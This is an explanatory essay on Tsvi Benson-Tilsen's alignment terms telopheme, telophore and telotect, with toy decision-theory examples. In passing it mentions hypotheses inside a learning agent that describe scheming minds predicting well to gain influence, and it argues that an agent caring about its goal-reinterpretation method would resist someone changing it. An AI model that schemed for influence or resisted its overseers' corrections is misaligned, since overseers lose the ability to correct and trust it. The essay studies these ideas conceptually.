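# Telopheme, telophore and telotect: Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's terms for goals in minds

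## The question behind the terms, and the telopheme as the statement of a goal

The telopheme, the telophore and the telotect are three parts of what people usually lump together as a mind's goal. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who posts online as tsvibt, coined the words in his essay *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*, which he finished on June 7, 2023. The telopheme is the statement of the goal within the mind. The telophore makes that statement govern what the mind does, and the telotect is whatever builds both.

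Benson-Tilsen came to the subject through AI alignment, the study of how to build artificial minds that have the effects people want. He joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in June 2017 to work on the foundations of rational agency. Mother Jones (2026) reports that after seven years he decided that neither he nor anyone else was currently smart enough to solve the problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which argues for editing the genes of human embryos.

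He coins words because he thinks the existing ones fail. In *The possible shared Craft of deliberate Lexicogenesis* (2023), posted a few weeks before the telopheme essay, he argued that difficult new thoughts need new language, and he counted minds among the subjects that lack good words. That September, in *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), he wrote that nobody knows what sort of mental element determines a mind's effects, or at least not well enough to choose those effects. In his view, the everyday words (value, intention, wanting, goal, trying, motive) are confused, and the best-known formal substitute, the utility function, captures only some of what people mean by them. He thought dropping these words would not help, because a machine that plans by looking at consequences still has to get its ends from somewhere.

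His remedy, the "hermeneutic net" of the title, is to examine all the related concepts together, because revising any one of them calls the others into question, and to coin a word whenever a new concept seems worth keeping. The word may even come first, naming an idea that its users do not yet understand clearly. "Telopheme" is roughly that kind of word.

### What determines a mind's effects

The terms grew out of a question that Benson-Tilsen (2023) had asked two months earlier, in an essay dated April 9: what determines the effects of a mind? By a mind's effects he means the difference between the cosmos with that mind in it and the cosmos as it would have been without it. He is interested in the direction of this difference rather than its size, which depends on how strong the mind is. He is also asking only about ultimate effects, which exclude whatever the mind does merely as a step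 toward something else. For example, if a builder puts up scaffolding to mend a roof and then takes it down, the ultimate effect is the mended roof.

Benson-Tilsen defines a "mind" as anything that has large effects in the way that let humans remake the surface of the Earth. This excludes bombs, which have large effects for their size but produce them in another way.

The notion of "ultimate" is less clear than it looks. A commenter on the essay objected that nothing is reversible in a universe where all moments exist equally, and that everything may end in disorder in the very long run. Benson-Tilsen replied that "reversible" does need more explication, but that he will trust the obvious intuition behind it until someone shows otherwise. That is a reasonable way to keep working, but the telopheme still depends on a term he has not defined.

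One answer to his question is that everything physical about the mind determines its effects, including its neurons or transistors, the data it sees and the tasks it takes on. Benson-Tilsen grants that this is a sufficient cause. Looking for a minimal cause may not narrow it down much, because nearly everything in a mind influences nearly everything else, so the minimal cause could be all of it. He objects that the answer is at the wrong level of description. Someone who asks why you moved your hand wants to hear that you were trying to make a snapping noise, not get a complete record of which neurons fired. And someone who wants to change a mind's effects on the world would learn from such a record only that they should change something, somewhere.

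A cheekier answer is that a mind's effects determine its effects. That would be enough if you could run the mind, look at what it did to the world, adjust it, and run it again as often as you liked. You could then get the effects you wanted without learning what inside the mind caused them. But nobody can check even simple programs this way. A function that sorts lists has too many possible inputs, since twenty different items alone can be arranged in about 2.4 quintillion orders. Programmers trust a sorting function because they understand how it works, and Benson-Tilsen wants the same kind of understanding of minds.

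He also doesn't accept "the whole mind" as an answer to what determines a mind's effects, although it is true and leaves nothing out. He compares the question to asking where in a computer addition happens. The arithmetic unit is involved, and so are the code, the memory if the numbers are big, and sometimes the graphics processor. Someone who answers "the whole computer" has missed the point of the question.

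These answers are of no use to a *specifier*, Benson-Tilsen's word for someone outside the mind who tries to choose its ultimate effects. He had the same aim two years later in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), where he asks for a channel that human operators can conveniently use to determine a mind's ultimate effects. He therefore looks for an element that, had it been different, would have changed the mind's ultimate effects. Almost any element meets this condition to a small degree, so he adds that the element must determine the effects comprehensively, meaning that someone who knows it can ignore most of the mind's other details and still know what the ultimate effects will be. The element must also last, because in a mind that can change itself, a rule that simply dictates certain actions tends to lose out to whatever deeper purpose organises the mind.

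He wants three further properties, which recur throughout his later discussion. An element is *dense* if it is small relative to how much it determines. Human caring, for example, has low density. In *Ah Motiva 2* he describes how a person's care for a friend is spread across habits of attention, memories, and skills that call for the friend's company. A trusted note saying that so-and-so is a good friend would determine the same value somewhat more densely.

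An element is *knowable* if the specifier can tell that it is the one in charge. It is *wieldy* if the specifier can use it, so it must concern the kinds of thing the specifier cares about and be expressed in a language the specifier knows or can learn. Benson-Tilsen doubts that neurons or the weights of a neural network could qualify, because those are not the kinds of thing people care about. At one point he suggests "wieldy" as a better word for "small", which would make it nearly the same as density. But the two differ, since a single number in a network might change the whole outcome and still be useless to a specifier who did not know which way to set it.

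The element has to work in a mind that grows mostly under its own power. Benson-Tilsen calls it a shell game to say that whoever made the mind thereby specified its effects. If the maker controls every detail, the mind has no creativity and is nearly useless, because the point of making a mind is to draw on understanding that its maker lacks. But if the mind discovers things for itself, the maker still has to explain what determines how it will use them.

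He says that some minds may have no suitable element, because nothing in them densely determines their effects. In a 2026 discussion under the post *We are confused about agency*, he conceded that he had probably misstated the question, but still considered it almost wholly unaddressed. The post's author doubted that it has a clean general answer.

### The goal-sayer

In June 2023 Benson-Tilsen gave the name "telopheme" to the element he was looking for, the element of a mind that states the mind's ultimate effects and, by stating them, determines them. He also calls it a rudder, the part that a specifier would turn to steer.

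*Telo-* comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose, which here stands for ultimate effects. Benson-Tilsen takes *-pheme* from "blaspheme", which he glosses as "deceive-speak", and he reads the whole word as "goal-sayer". He admits that he knows no Ancient Greek and that the form is probably wrong, since it should mark the one who does the saying and doesn't. He is right that *-pheme* relates to speech, since Le Feuvre, in *βλάβη + φήμη*, gives *phēmē*, "utterance", as the second part of the Greek *blasphēmos*. But *phēmē* means what is said, not the person who says it, which is the fault he suspected. The first part of *blasphēmos* is obscure; an old derivation makes it "damage", so "deceive" is at best a guess.

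The fault matters a little, because it can lead readers to mistake the telopheme for the goal's meaning or for the outcome the mind is aiming at. The English ending "-eme" encourages the same mistake, since linguists modelled "morpheme" and "sememe" on "phoneme", and a sememe is a unit of meaning. A telopheme is a working part of a mind. It is like a city council's signed order for a bridge, a sheet of paper that exists before the bridge does.

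Benson-Tilsen's one clear example is the utility function of an omnipotent "classical Cartesian agent". A utility function is a rule that gives each possible world a number for how good it is. A classical Cartesian agent is an idealised decision-maker that stands apart from the world it acts on, much as the mind stands apart from matter in Descartes. It has a world model, the part that predicts what would follow from each thing the agent could do. In the standard version the agent scores every policy open to it by the formula

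score(policy) = Σ P(w | policy) × U(w)

and follows the policy with the highest score. The sum runs over all possible worlds *w*. P(w | policy) is the probability that the world model gives to *w* if the agent follows that policy, and U(w) is the utility of *w*.

An invented example, much smaller than anything in the essay, illustrates the parts. An agent can either plant an empty lot or pave it. Its world model assigns a probability of 0.9 to getting a garden by planting and 0.2 to getting one by paving (for example, because weeds grow through the asphalt and the owner lets them stay). Otherwise the lot becomes a car park. The agent's utility function assigns 10 to a garden and 0 to a car park.

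| Policy | Chance of a garden | Chance of a car park | Score with garden 10, car park 0 | Score with garden 0, car park 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| Pave | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 |

So the agent plants. If the two utilities are swapped and nothing else changes, it paves. The score for planting minus the score for paving always equals 0.7 × (U(garden) − U(car park)), so the agent plants whenever it rates the garden higher, however small the margin, and paves whenever it rates the car park higher.

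A meddler could also make the agent pave by swapping the two rows of probabilities in the world model, so that paving looks like the likelier way to get a garden. But the agent would then be making a mistake, and if it learned from experience, it would notice that paving produces car parks and go back to planting. No similar correction would undo the swap of utilities, because an agent that rates car parks higher has no reason to regret getting one. This is why the utility function, and not the world model, is the candidate for telopheme here, even though both affect what the agent does.

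The garden agent's utility function determines what it attempts but not the outcome, since the agent ends up with a car park one time in ten even when it plants. Benson-Tilsen makes his own agent omnipotent so that the function determines both. An omnipotent agent can bring about any world, so it brings about the one with the highest utility.

### The three properties and the "big if"

The garden agent is too simple to show density well, because its world model consists of two independent probabilities and its utility function of two numbers. Density is easier to see when the agent's behaviour is more complex. If planting took ten thousand steps, including getting permits and replacing seedlings after a frost, the same two numbers would still determine the purpose of every step. Benson-Tilsen similarly says that one can imagine a compact utility function behind his agent's very complex behaviour.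 He sensibly hedges this with "perhaps", since a function that rates every possible world according to everything people care about might not be compact.

The agent is also knowable, because anyone who reads its scoring rule can see, without watching it work, that the utilities determine which outcome it pursues. Its wieldiness is more fragile. The specifier changed the outcome by exchanging two numbers, and this worked because "garden" and "car park" meant the same thing to the specifier as they did in the agent's world model. Such changes require a faithful translation of the specifier's language about possible worlds into the agent's, which Benson-Tilsen calls a "big if". The specifier also needs access to the utility function, which is perhaps easier to arrange.

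Suppose the agent's world model has no entry for gardens and sorts outcomes by how much green a camera on a nearby roof can see. A specifier who wants a garden will attach the 10 to "mostly green", and may get plastic turf or a coat of green paint. The utility function would still be dense, and anyone could still see that it determined the agent's effects, but the specifier would have chosen the wrong effects.

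A better label does not always solve this. In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, Benson-Tilsen imagines explaining a game between two chess grandmasters to a beginner. A grandmaster weakens a pawn chain, a line of pawns that protect one another. The beginner lacks this concept, and it can't be explained well in terms of the attacks and blocks the beginner does know. Spelling it out pawn by pawn amounts to teaching the beginner what a pawn chain is. Benson-Tilsen uses the example to show how hard it would be for a machine to report honestly on its thinking to people who lack its concepts. A specifier who understands the world less well than the agent has the same difficulty, and has to learn some of the agent's concepts before knowing what a given setting of the utilities would bring about.

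Benson-Tilsen points out that calling something a goal-*sayer* implies that ultimate effects can be put into words or some other notation. This is easy to accept for a garden and a car park. But if an agent represents its world only partly explicitly, its utility function would also be only partly explicit, and it is less clear what a specifier could write down.

### From the element to its surroundings

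In April, Benson-Tilsen asked what sort of element can determine a mind's effects. By the June essay, he thinks he should have asked what a mind must be like for any element to do this.

Ordinary talk hides the difference. People speak of "putting a goal into an agent", as though the agent already had a slot and only its contents were left to decide. They also speak of "pointing" an agent at something, as though it could already travel in a chosen direction. The garden agent does have a slot, because its designer wrote a rule that looks up two utilities and acts on them. A pocket calculator storing the same two numbers, 10 and 0, would not produce a garden, because it lacks everything that would make them a goal, which Benson-Tilsen calls the telophore. A mind that grew largely on its own may have had nobody to reserve a slot in it. He thinks humans do not have a telopheme, at least not yet.

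## The telophore, which makes a stated goal effective, and the telotect, which builds both

Benson-Tilsen defines the telophore as the minimal set of elements sufficient to make a telopheme determine a mind's ultimate effects. The garden agent has a telophore, but the calculator doesn't. The ending *-phore* means "bearer", as in "phosphorus" (light-bearer), so "telophore" means "goal-bearer". He considered the name "agency-structures" but found "agency" ambiguous and too focused on taking actions rather than having effects.

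A small change to the garden agent shows what the telophore contributes. Suppose the instruction "always pave" replaces the step that compares scores, while the utilities stay the same. The agent now ends up with a car park four times in five. Swapping the utilities makes no difference, because no part of the agent uses them. They are now just a label that reads "utility function", which Benson-Tilsen calls "an inscription on a box".

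The instruction "always plant" would do the same damage less visibly. The agent would still get its garden nine times in ten, and an observer would find that the results matched the label. But a specifier who swapped the utilities to get a car park would keep getting gardens. So a match between a mind's stated goal and its behaviour doesn't show that the statement controls the behaviour. For that, the mind also needs machinery that would have turned a different statement into a different outcome.

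### How much of the mind to include

In the garden agent, the telophore seems to include everything except the utilities: the world model, the list of policies, the scoring, and the rule that picks the winner. Benson-Tilsen notices the same about his omnipotent agent and rejects this answer as "too wide a net". The concept wouldn't help if you had to understand the whole agent to know that its utility function was in charge. He therefore requires the telophore to be minimal, so that if you remove any part, the rest is no longer enough to make the goal effective.

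The world model is the easiest part to trim. You can know that the utilities govern the garden agent without knowing the exact probabilities in its world model. It gives a garden a probability of 0.9 from planting and 0.2 from paving, but it would make the same choices with 0.6 and 0.5. You only need to know that planting is more likely than paving to produce a garden, and that the world model ranks the two policies correctly. An agent with more outcomes to weigh needs a more accurate model, but the requirement is still general: the model must correctly predict what would follow from each policy.

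You can sometimes know that a world model will meet this requirement without looking at its contents. Benson-Tilsen's example is an agent that learns by Bayesian updating. It starts with a probability for each of a very wide range of hypotheses, and shifts probability towards those whose predictions fit its observations. Suppose the garden agent begins 99 percent sure that planting produces a garden one time in five, and gives 1 percent to the true rate of nine times in ten. It then sees nine of ten planted lots become gardens. Each garden multiplies the odds of the true hypothesis by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and the one failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. The odds go from 99 to 1 against the true hypothesis to about 955 to 1 in favour. Someone who knew the updating rule could have predicted that the agent would come to favour the true hypothesis, without knowing which lots it saw.

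His other example is a theorem prover. You can know that it will reach only conclusions that follow from its axioms, without knowing what they are. The guarantee is weaker for the learner, which can only find out about things that leave evidence. Benson-Tilsen also makes an exception for "possession by manifested hypothetical demons". He presumably means that some hypotheses in such a wide range would describe scheming minds, which might predict well for a while to gain influence.

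These examples reduce what an observer has to understand, which may not be the same as reducing the set of parts. The garden agent could not score anything without the 0.9 and the 0.2. One reading that fits both is that the telophore includes the learning process but not what it has learned, since the process will restore any beliefs that are erased, but nothing will restore the process itself.

In the comments on his essay, Benson-Tilsen gives an example that supports this reading. He values blueberries, which requires being able to refer to them, and he learned to do that partly by picking them up. Different hands would have served about as well if they were equally versatile, but something has to play the role that hands play. When a commenter compared the telophore to symbol grounding, the process that connects symbols to the things they stand for, Benson-Tilsen agreed that the two are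 alike but thought that "symbol grounding" emphasizes knowledge.

There can be more than one minimal sufficient set. If the garden agent had two copies of its scoring routine and could run on either, each copy together with the rest of the machinery would be such a set, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one of them as *the* telophore.

### How far the telophore extends

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among options given some beliefs and a goal. Benson-Tilsen argues that it can't be the whole telophore, because without a world model it can't translate a stated goal into effects. If the garden agent kept the rule "follow the policy with the highest score" but had no probabilities, it would have no scores to compare.

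The telophore may extend outside the mind. Benson-Tilsen imagines a strong mind that is "corrigible" by a human, by which he means that the human can modify it in any way. He says that if this mind has a telopheme, its telophore spans both the mind and the human. Suppose the garden agent's owner looks over its settings every morning and can change any of them. The 10 and the 0 will lead to a garden only if she keeps leaving them alone, and nothing inside the agent explains why she does. She may like gardens, or she may not understand the settings. Predicting what will happen to the lot requires knowing which is true.

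This argument has no clear stopping point. The owner's brother may also have the password, and a court may be able to order a change. By the same reasoning, if many people can alter a mind, its telophore includes whatever keeps each of them from doing so. This is consistent with minimality, since the minimal set may be large, but a large set makes minimality less useful, because its purpose was to spare people from having to understand everything.

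### An encrypted goal

Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether a utility function is still a telopheme if it is encrypted and the agent decrypts it whenever it makes a choice. In that case, outsiders can't predict how the world will end up, and they can't choose how it will end up without learning how the telophore does the decrypting.

In a one-digit version of the case, the garden agent stores a ciphertext and a key, each either 0 or 1. It pursues a garden if they match and a car park if they differ. An outsider who sees only that the ciphertext is 1 learns nothing about the goal. Still, the ciphertext has much of what a telopheme needs. It is tiny, and anyone who knows the design knows that changing it makes the agent pursue the other outcome. But it lacks wieldiness, because a specifier without the key can't tell whether to set it to 0 or 1.

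But all of this is equally true of the key. Nothing in the agent's workings marks one digit as the statement of the goal and the other as part of the machinery that interprets it. Calling the pair of digits the telopheme works here, but a mind that nobody designed may have no obvious pair. Benson-Tilsen has the same doubt about goals that are inexplicit or provisional.

He nevertheless suspects that nearly all minds have a telophore, including those without a telopheme. He thinks that minds that keep creating new understanding tend to become coherent, and that the telophore forms from their self-reinforcing tendencies. This stretches his definition, under which every telophore belongs to some telopheme. He first illustrated the idea with the parental drive of a person who has no children, but later redescribed that example. Another illustration would be a garden agent whose scoring machinery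 is in place but whose two utilities are still blank.

### The telotect

The telotect, or goal-maker, fills in those blanks and builds the machinery around them. The term has the same ending as "architect". Benson-Tilsen defines it as all the elements that cause a mind to end up making X happen, including forces, processes, selection, decisions and optimisation.

Benson-Tilsen notes that "the mind makes X happen" can be split into two facts: the mind makes something specific happen, which is the telophore's work, and that something is X, which the telopheme determines. An engineer might have written the garden agent's scoring rule and the owner might have typed in the utilities a year later, so the two makers could have had separate names. Benson-Tilsen calls both the telotect because, in a mind that grows naturally, whatever builds the machinery may be intertwined with whatever writes the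 goal. He also regards the single fact that the mind makes X happen as simpler than the two it can be split into.

The definition of the telotect is broader than the word "maker" suggests, because it covers everything that leads the mind to bring about X, including the telopheme and the telophore themselves. Benson-Tilsen uses "the rest of the telotect" for the elements that help to make a mind what it is and then drop out. His clearest example is biological evolution, which belongs to the telotect because it is a search that found humanity, but "perhaps, mostly" does not belong to the telophore.

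A constitution can be part of both the telophore and the telotect. The city council's signed order for a bridge is effective because the city's charter obliges the treasurer to pay and the engineers to build, so the charter is part of the telophore. The charter is also part of the telotect, because it helped make the council able to have goals. Benson-Tilsen says that new "rules of the game" tend to be elements of the telotect and sometimes become elements of the telophore that results. His other examples are the discovery of a law about how to reason, and an amendment in Nomic, a game in which players change the rules.

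Part of the telotect has no place in time, because Benson-Tilsen includes logical facts, such as the fact that a certain search procedure favours elements that make strategic action possible. Suppose a designer generates thousands of random rules for managing empty lots, tries each in a hundred towns, and keeps the one that produces the most gardens. In some towns gardens need watering, and in others watering drowns them, so a rule that predicts well before acting will produce more gardens than any rule that does the same thing everywhere. This fact helps explain why the search ends with an agent that has a world model, but it was true before the designer began and is not an event in the agent's past.

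### A decision theory that replaces itself

Benson-Tilsen's most technical example is causal decision theory (CDT). The garden agent scores each policy using the probability of a world *if the agent follows that policy*, and decision theorists disagree about how to read this "if". An agent that uses CDT imagines changing its action and everything the action would cause, while holding everything else fixed.

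This is harmless until someone predicts the agent, as happens in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give a version in *Functional Decision Theory* with a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicts that the agent will take only that box. Otherwise, she leaves it empty.

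Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents, so an agent that uses CDT takes both, whatever p is. The predictor usually foresees this, so such agents average 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. Agents who take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000.

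Suppose the agent can rewrite its own program on Monday and will face two of these problems on Wednesday. One predictor read its program on Sunday and filled her boxes then. The other will read it on Tuesday. On Monday the agent still uses CDT, so it compares what each possible rewrite would cause.

| When the predictor reads the program | Value of a rewrite that takes one box | Value of a rewrite that takes both | What the agent chooses |
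|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, after the rewrite | $990,000 | $11,000 | Take one box |
| Sunday, before the rewrite | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Take both boxes |

The agent gains by rewriting itself to take one box from the second predictor, because the rewrite affects what she will find on Tuesday. The first predictor acted on Sunday, before the rewrite, so taking both of her boxes still looks $1,000 better to the agent. But she could work out from the old program how the agent would rewrite itself, so her opaque box is probably empty.

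*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, has a similar example in which an agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. The resulting program, called "Son-of-CDT" in the article, takes one box if the predictor's information dates from after 7am and both boxes if it dates from before. The agent doesn't need to know which problems it will meet, because the rule covers them all.

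Copying can have the same effect as prediction. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If the agent uses CDT and can rewrite itself before it is copied, it makes itself cooperate, so it and its copy each get 2. If it can first rewrite itself only after the copying, it doesn't make itself cooperate, because it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, and each gets 1. The agent's preferences are the same in both cases, so a utility function and accurate beliefs are not enough to determine what an agent will do. Its behavior also depends on how it imagines the results of actions it might take, which is a good reason to expect any telophore to include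 a decision theory.

But CDT can't be the telophore, at least in this agent. The telophore has to make the utility function determine the agent's *ultimate* effects, and an agent that uses CDT will choose to remove CDT but keep its utility function. CDT does play a large part in creating Son-of-CDT, which is arguably the main element of the agent's telophore, so Benson-Tilsen counts CDT as a main element of the telotect.

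This result holds only if the agent can rewrite itself and expects to meet predictors or copies. An agent with a fixed program would keep CDT no matter how badly CDT performed, and the garden agent, which nobody tries to predict, has no reason to replace it. So whether CDT belongs to a telophore depends partly on the mind's abilities and surroundings.

Philosophers disagree about whether the rewriting counts against CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares think it does, because they reserve "rational" for procedures that our best theory of choice endorses. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want its future self to choose by a different rule. Benson-Tilsen's example holds whichever side is right, because it requires only that the agent would make the change.

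Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Such an agent takes one box from both predictors. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, it has no reason to rewrite itself in any problem where the outcome depends only on how it behaves. That would make functional decision theory a better candidate for a telophore than CDT.

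Son-of-CDT, by contrast, always treats the moment of the first rewrite as special, and according to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, so will every further agent it builds. Soares and Fallenstein show how costly this could be. A blackmailer who has the agent's original source code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident the agent will pay, so the agent would do best to commit to refusing. But neither a CDT agent nor any successor it would choose sees a reason to make that commitment, because the blackmailer bases her prediction on the original code, which was written before the commitment.

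### What the telotect leaves alone

Benson-Tilsen infers from such cases that whatever the telotect changes can't be part of the telophore, so one can look for the telophore among the things the telotect doesn't change. He sees the effort to clarify decision theory as an attempt to isolate the telophore in this way. But not everything the telotect leaves unchanged is part of the telophore. For example, a programmer's comment in the garden agent's code might survive every rewrite because nothing depends on it, and minimality would still exclude it from the telophore.

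The test also assumes that a mind's construction can be separated from its operation. Benson-Tilsen describes the telotect as climbing a ladder to the telophore and then kicking the ladder away. Once you know the finished structure, learning the mind's history should not help you predict its ultimate effects. The mind would still want X if it had reached the same structure another way. Son-of-CDT meets this condition because the date that matters to it is written into its program, so an identical program with a different past would behave the same way.

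Benson-Tilsen admits that we lack the concepts to draw tight boundaries around telophores. One of his examples is democracy. The process that invents democracy is part of some telotect, but it is unclear whether it is also part of a telophore, or whether the telophore exists only once people have put democracy into practice. The arguing and persuading that produced the idea continue in the assembly after the first election, and sometimes lead to constitutional amendments. Because the same activity both builds the structure and runs it, the first election isn't a clear boundary.

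His other example is a person who wants children because they want to see more of themselves in humanity, and who endorses this desire on reflection, partly because of what they know about their evolutionary origin. Evolution, which was supposed to be part of the ladder, is therefore also one of the person's reasons, so they probably could not say that they would want children just as much whatever their history had been. You could object that only their belief about evolution matters now, and that it would have the same effect if it were false, but they would presumably drop the reason on learning that the belief was false.

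## Whether the three can be told apart

The first objections to the three terms come from Benson-Tilsen himself. After finishing the essay, he added bracketed notes to two of its examples, and each note removes a distinction that the example had made.

For example, Benson-Tilsen had described the protective drive of a person who has no children as a telophore without a telopheme. The drive is ready, but with nobody to protect, it isn't yet the pursuit of anything in particular. When a child arrives, the person attaches to it, and the drive becomes the goal "protect this child". In his note, Benson-Tilsen calls this description "a strange way of saying things". He would now say that the telophore is itself a kind of meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. Even before having children, the person prefers to acquire a certain sort of goal in a certain way.

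The garden agent shows why this is a problem. Suppose its two utilities start out blank, and a rule fills them in on the first day by polling the ten households on the street and giving 10 to whatever most of them want. Seven want a car park, so the agent paves. If the rule had been to ask the school next door, which wants a garden, the agent would have planted. Changing the rule changes what the agent does, just as swapping the utilities did, and the agent would have no reason to regret the change afterwards. The rule therefore belongs to the telopheme by that test. But it is also part of the machinery that was in place before the agent had a goal, and that machinery was supposed to be a telophore without a telopheme.

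You could even rewrite the rule as "bring about whatever most of the street wanted on the first day", which is a goal with no blanks in it. "Protect whatever children I come to have" has no blanks either. So whether the childless person has a goal, or only something that could become one, depends on how you choose to word it.

### When the agent's concepts change

His other revised example is an agent that learns to see the world in new terms and finds that its old goal no longer applies. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the agent's model of what its world consists of. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms. Its programmers then give it a quantum model that may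 not include atoms at all. The agent can't act on its goal until it has translated the goal into the new model's terms.

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes that a corridor has four locations, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five locations. De Blanc looks for the matching, from new locations to old and from old to new, that lets each model best predict the other's movements and observations. He had a program start from random matchings and improve them step by step. The best of ten runs matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle location about evenly between two old ones.

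The table compares this with a cruder translation, invented here, in which the agent counts steps from the left end.

| Location in the new model | Old location, by de Blanc's matching | Utility | Old location, counting from the left | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | none | undefined |

An agent that uses de Blanc's matching walks to the fifth location, while one that counts steps stops at the fourth. De Blanc finds the fifth more natural, but he allows that someone might argue for the fourth, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. The old utility function has no entry for a five-location corridor, so where the agent stops depends on the translation rule.

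In Benson-Tilsen's own version, the agent looks back at its past behaviour, asks what goals would explain it in the new terms, and adopts those goals. He first gave this procedure as an example of something in the telotect but not in the telophore or the telopheme, because it sets the goal and then has no further role. In his later note he moves it into the telopheme, "in a form not yet understood by us", because a preference about how to resolve unclear preferences is part of what the mind wants.

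The reasoning seems to be that as a mind keeps learning, it will meet possibilities that its goals don't yet rank, and how it ranks them changes its ultimate effects. If a meta-preference decides the ranking, nobody can know those effects without knowing the meta-preference, so on this reasoning the meta-preference has to count as part of the goal's statement. But it also rewrites the mind's other goals, which is the telotect's role, and keeps them effective when the mind's concepts change, which is the telophore's role.

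Something can determine an outcome without being part of what an agent wants. If the corridor agent tossed a coin to choose between the fourth and fifth locations, the coin would determine where it stood but wouldn't be part of its goal. I think most meta-preferences are different, because an agent that cares how it reinterprets its goals would resist someone changing its method, though it wouldn't mind someone changing the coin.

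### When the goal calls on the whole mind

If meta-preferences were short rules, the telopheme would be a little larger than it first appeared. But Benson-Tilsen worries that they may be "essentially inexplicit" because they draw on the whole mind. In that case, he writes in the same note, "the telopheme idea is just confused". He had already rejected "the whole mind" as an answer because it would be no use to a specifier.

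His November 2025 essay on values and novelty, *Ah Motiva 2*, gives a reason to expect this. Some *metavalues*, his term for values that create or change other values, work by interpreting the mind that has them. For example, a person concludes that God gave them a voice so that they could sing. They already had the voice, but they gain a new value, singing, by reading a purpose into it. The agent that works out its goals from its past behaviour does something similar. Interpreting one part of a mind requires context from many other parts, much as understanding a difficult message may require knowing the sender's history and aims. So a metavalue of this kind draws on a great deal of the mind whenever it operates.

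*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar view from biology. It traces an organism's values to many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, which evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. It concludes that no single utility function could replace them. Mixed origins alone don't establish this conclusion, because a complicated function could still describe what the mechanisms jointly favour. But they make it less likely that anyone will find a compact utility function encoded in an organism.

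De Blanc's matching rule is a partial counterexample, because it is a method for reinterpreting goals that fits in one formula. It can be applied in an ontological crisis without using the rest of the agent. However, de Blanc describes it as ad hoc, it covers only models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. It shows that a meta-preference can be explicit in a simple model of a corridor, which is far from enough to show that one can be explicit in a mind that develops its own theories of physics.

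### Goals about how to decide

In the comments on the telopheme essay, a reader suggested that some goals may constrain the structures that bear and build them. The reader gave democracy, freedom, autonomy, justice, corrigibility and rationality as examples, but wondered whether all of these should count as telophemes.

A garden and a car park don't constrain the machinery that pursues them, so the garden agent could switch from one goal to the other without changing its machinery. But suppose the goal is that the people on the street decide by vote what happens to the lot. An agent that scores the options privately and imposes the winner defeats this goal, even if it predicts the vote perfectly, because the people haven't decided. The agent needs machinery to hold a vote and carry out the result.

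Benson-Tilsen replied that the question shows how the concepts, as he had laid them out, "don't really work". He now thought liking a certain process, or liking certain properties of a mind, should have the same standing as any other value, and that this "pretty firmly blurs" the line between telopheme and telophore.

The distinction blurs because the vote is both the machinery that turns the street's wishes into a garden or a car park and the thing the agent wants. A specifier who replaced the vote with a faster procedure, meaning only to improve the machinery, would change the goal. The constraint alone wouldn't blur the distinction, since a lock constrains the shape of its key and the two are still easy to tell apart.

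*Ah Motiva 2* develops the point with the example of a parliament. Someone who values parliamentary government wants a parliament to decide on budgets and laws, but doesn't necessarily favour any particular one. Benson-Tilsen calls this a *process value*. An observer could work out a ranking of possible worlds from the parliament's decisions after they were made, but might have to simulate the debates in full to work it out beforehand.

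He adds that a process value lasts only if it can keep up with what the mind learns. A parliament that can't understand a powerful new technology will lose control to whoever can. If the technology is a new way of thinking, a parliament that wants to ban it will need police who understand it well enough to recognise it. So the value can't consist of a finished list of topics and procedures for handling them.

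The parliament also weakens his case that the telopheme is confused. He compares it to a table that many things rest on, which touches them all but isn't made of them. Similarly, a goal can draw on a whole mind without being spread through it. The rules of a parliament fit in a book, which is small for what it determines, so it may well be dense. Whether it is wieldy depends on what the specifier wants. Writing the rules is enough if they want the street to govern itself, but if they want a garden, the rules only settle who decides whether there will be one.

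### Hands, eyes and questions about lunch

The reader who compared the telophore to symbol grounding then proposed "value grounding" for the analogous problem with goals, and thought that values partly depend on knowledge. Benson-Tilsen agreed, linked to an essay of his from September 2023, and posted the passage about blueberries and hands.

Benson-Tilsen's visual system is so practised at finding blueberries that he notices them sooner than you would, and his spatial memory keeps track of the nearest ones. He argues that without his eyes and hands, no deeper circuit in him would be about blueberries. This is his answer to anyone who might say that the value itself sits in such a circuit and that the eyes and hands merely serve it. If he is right, a telopheme can't specify anything until part of the telophore is in place.

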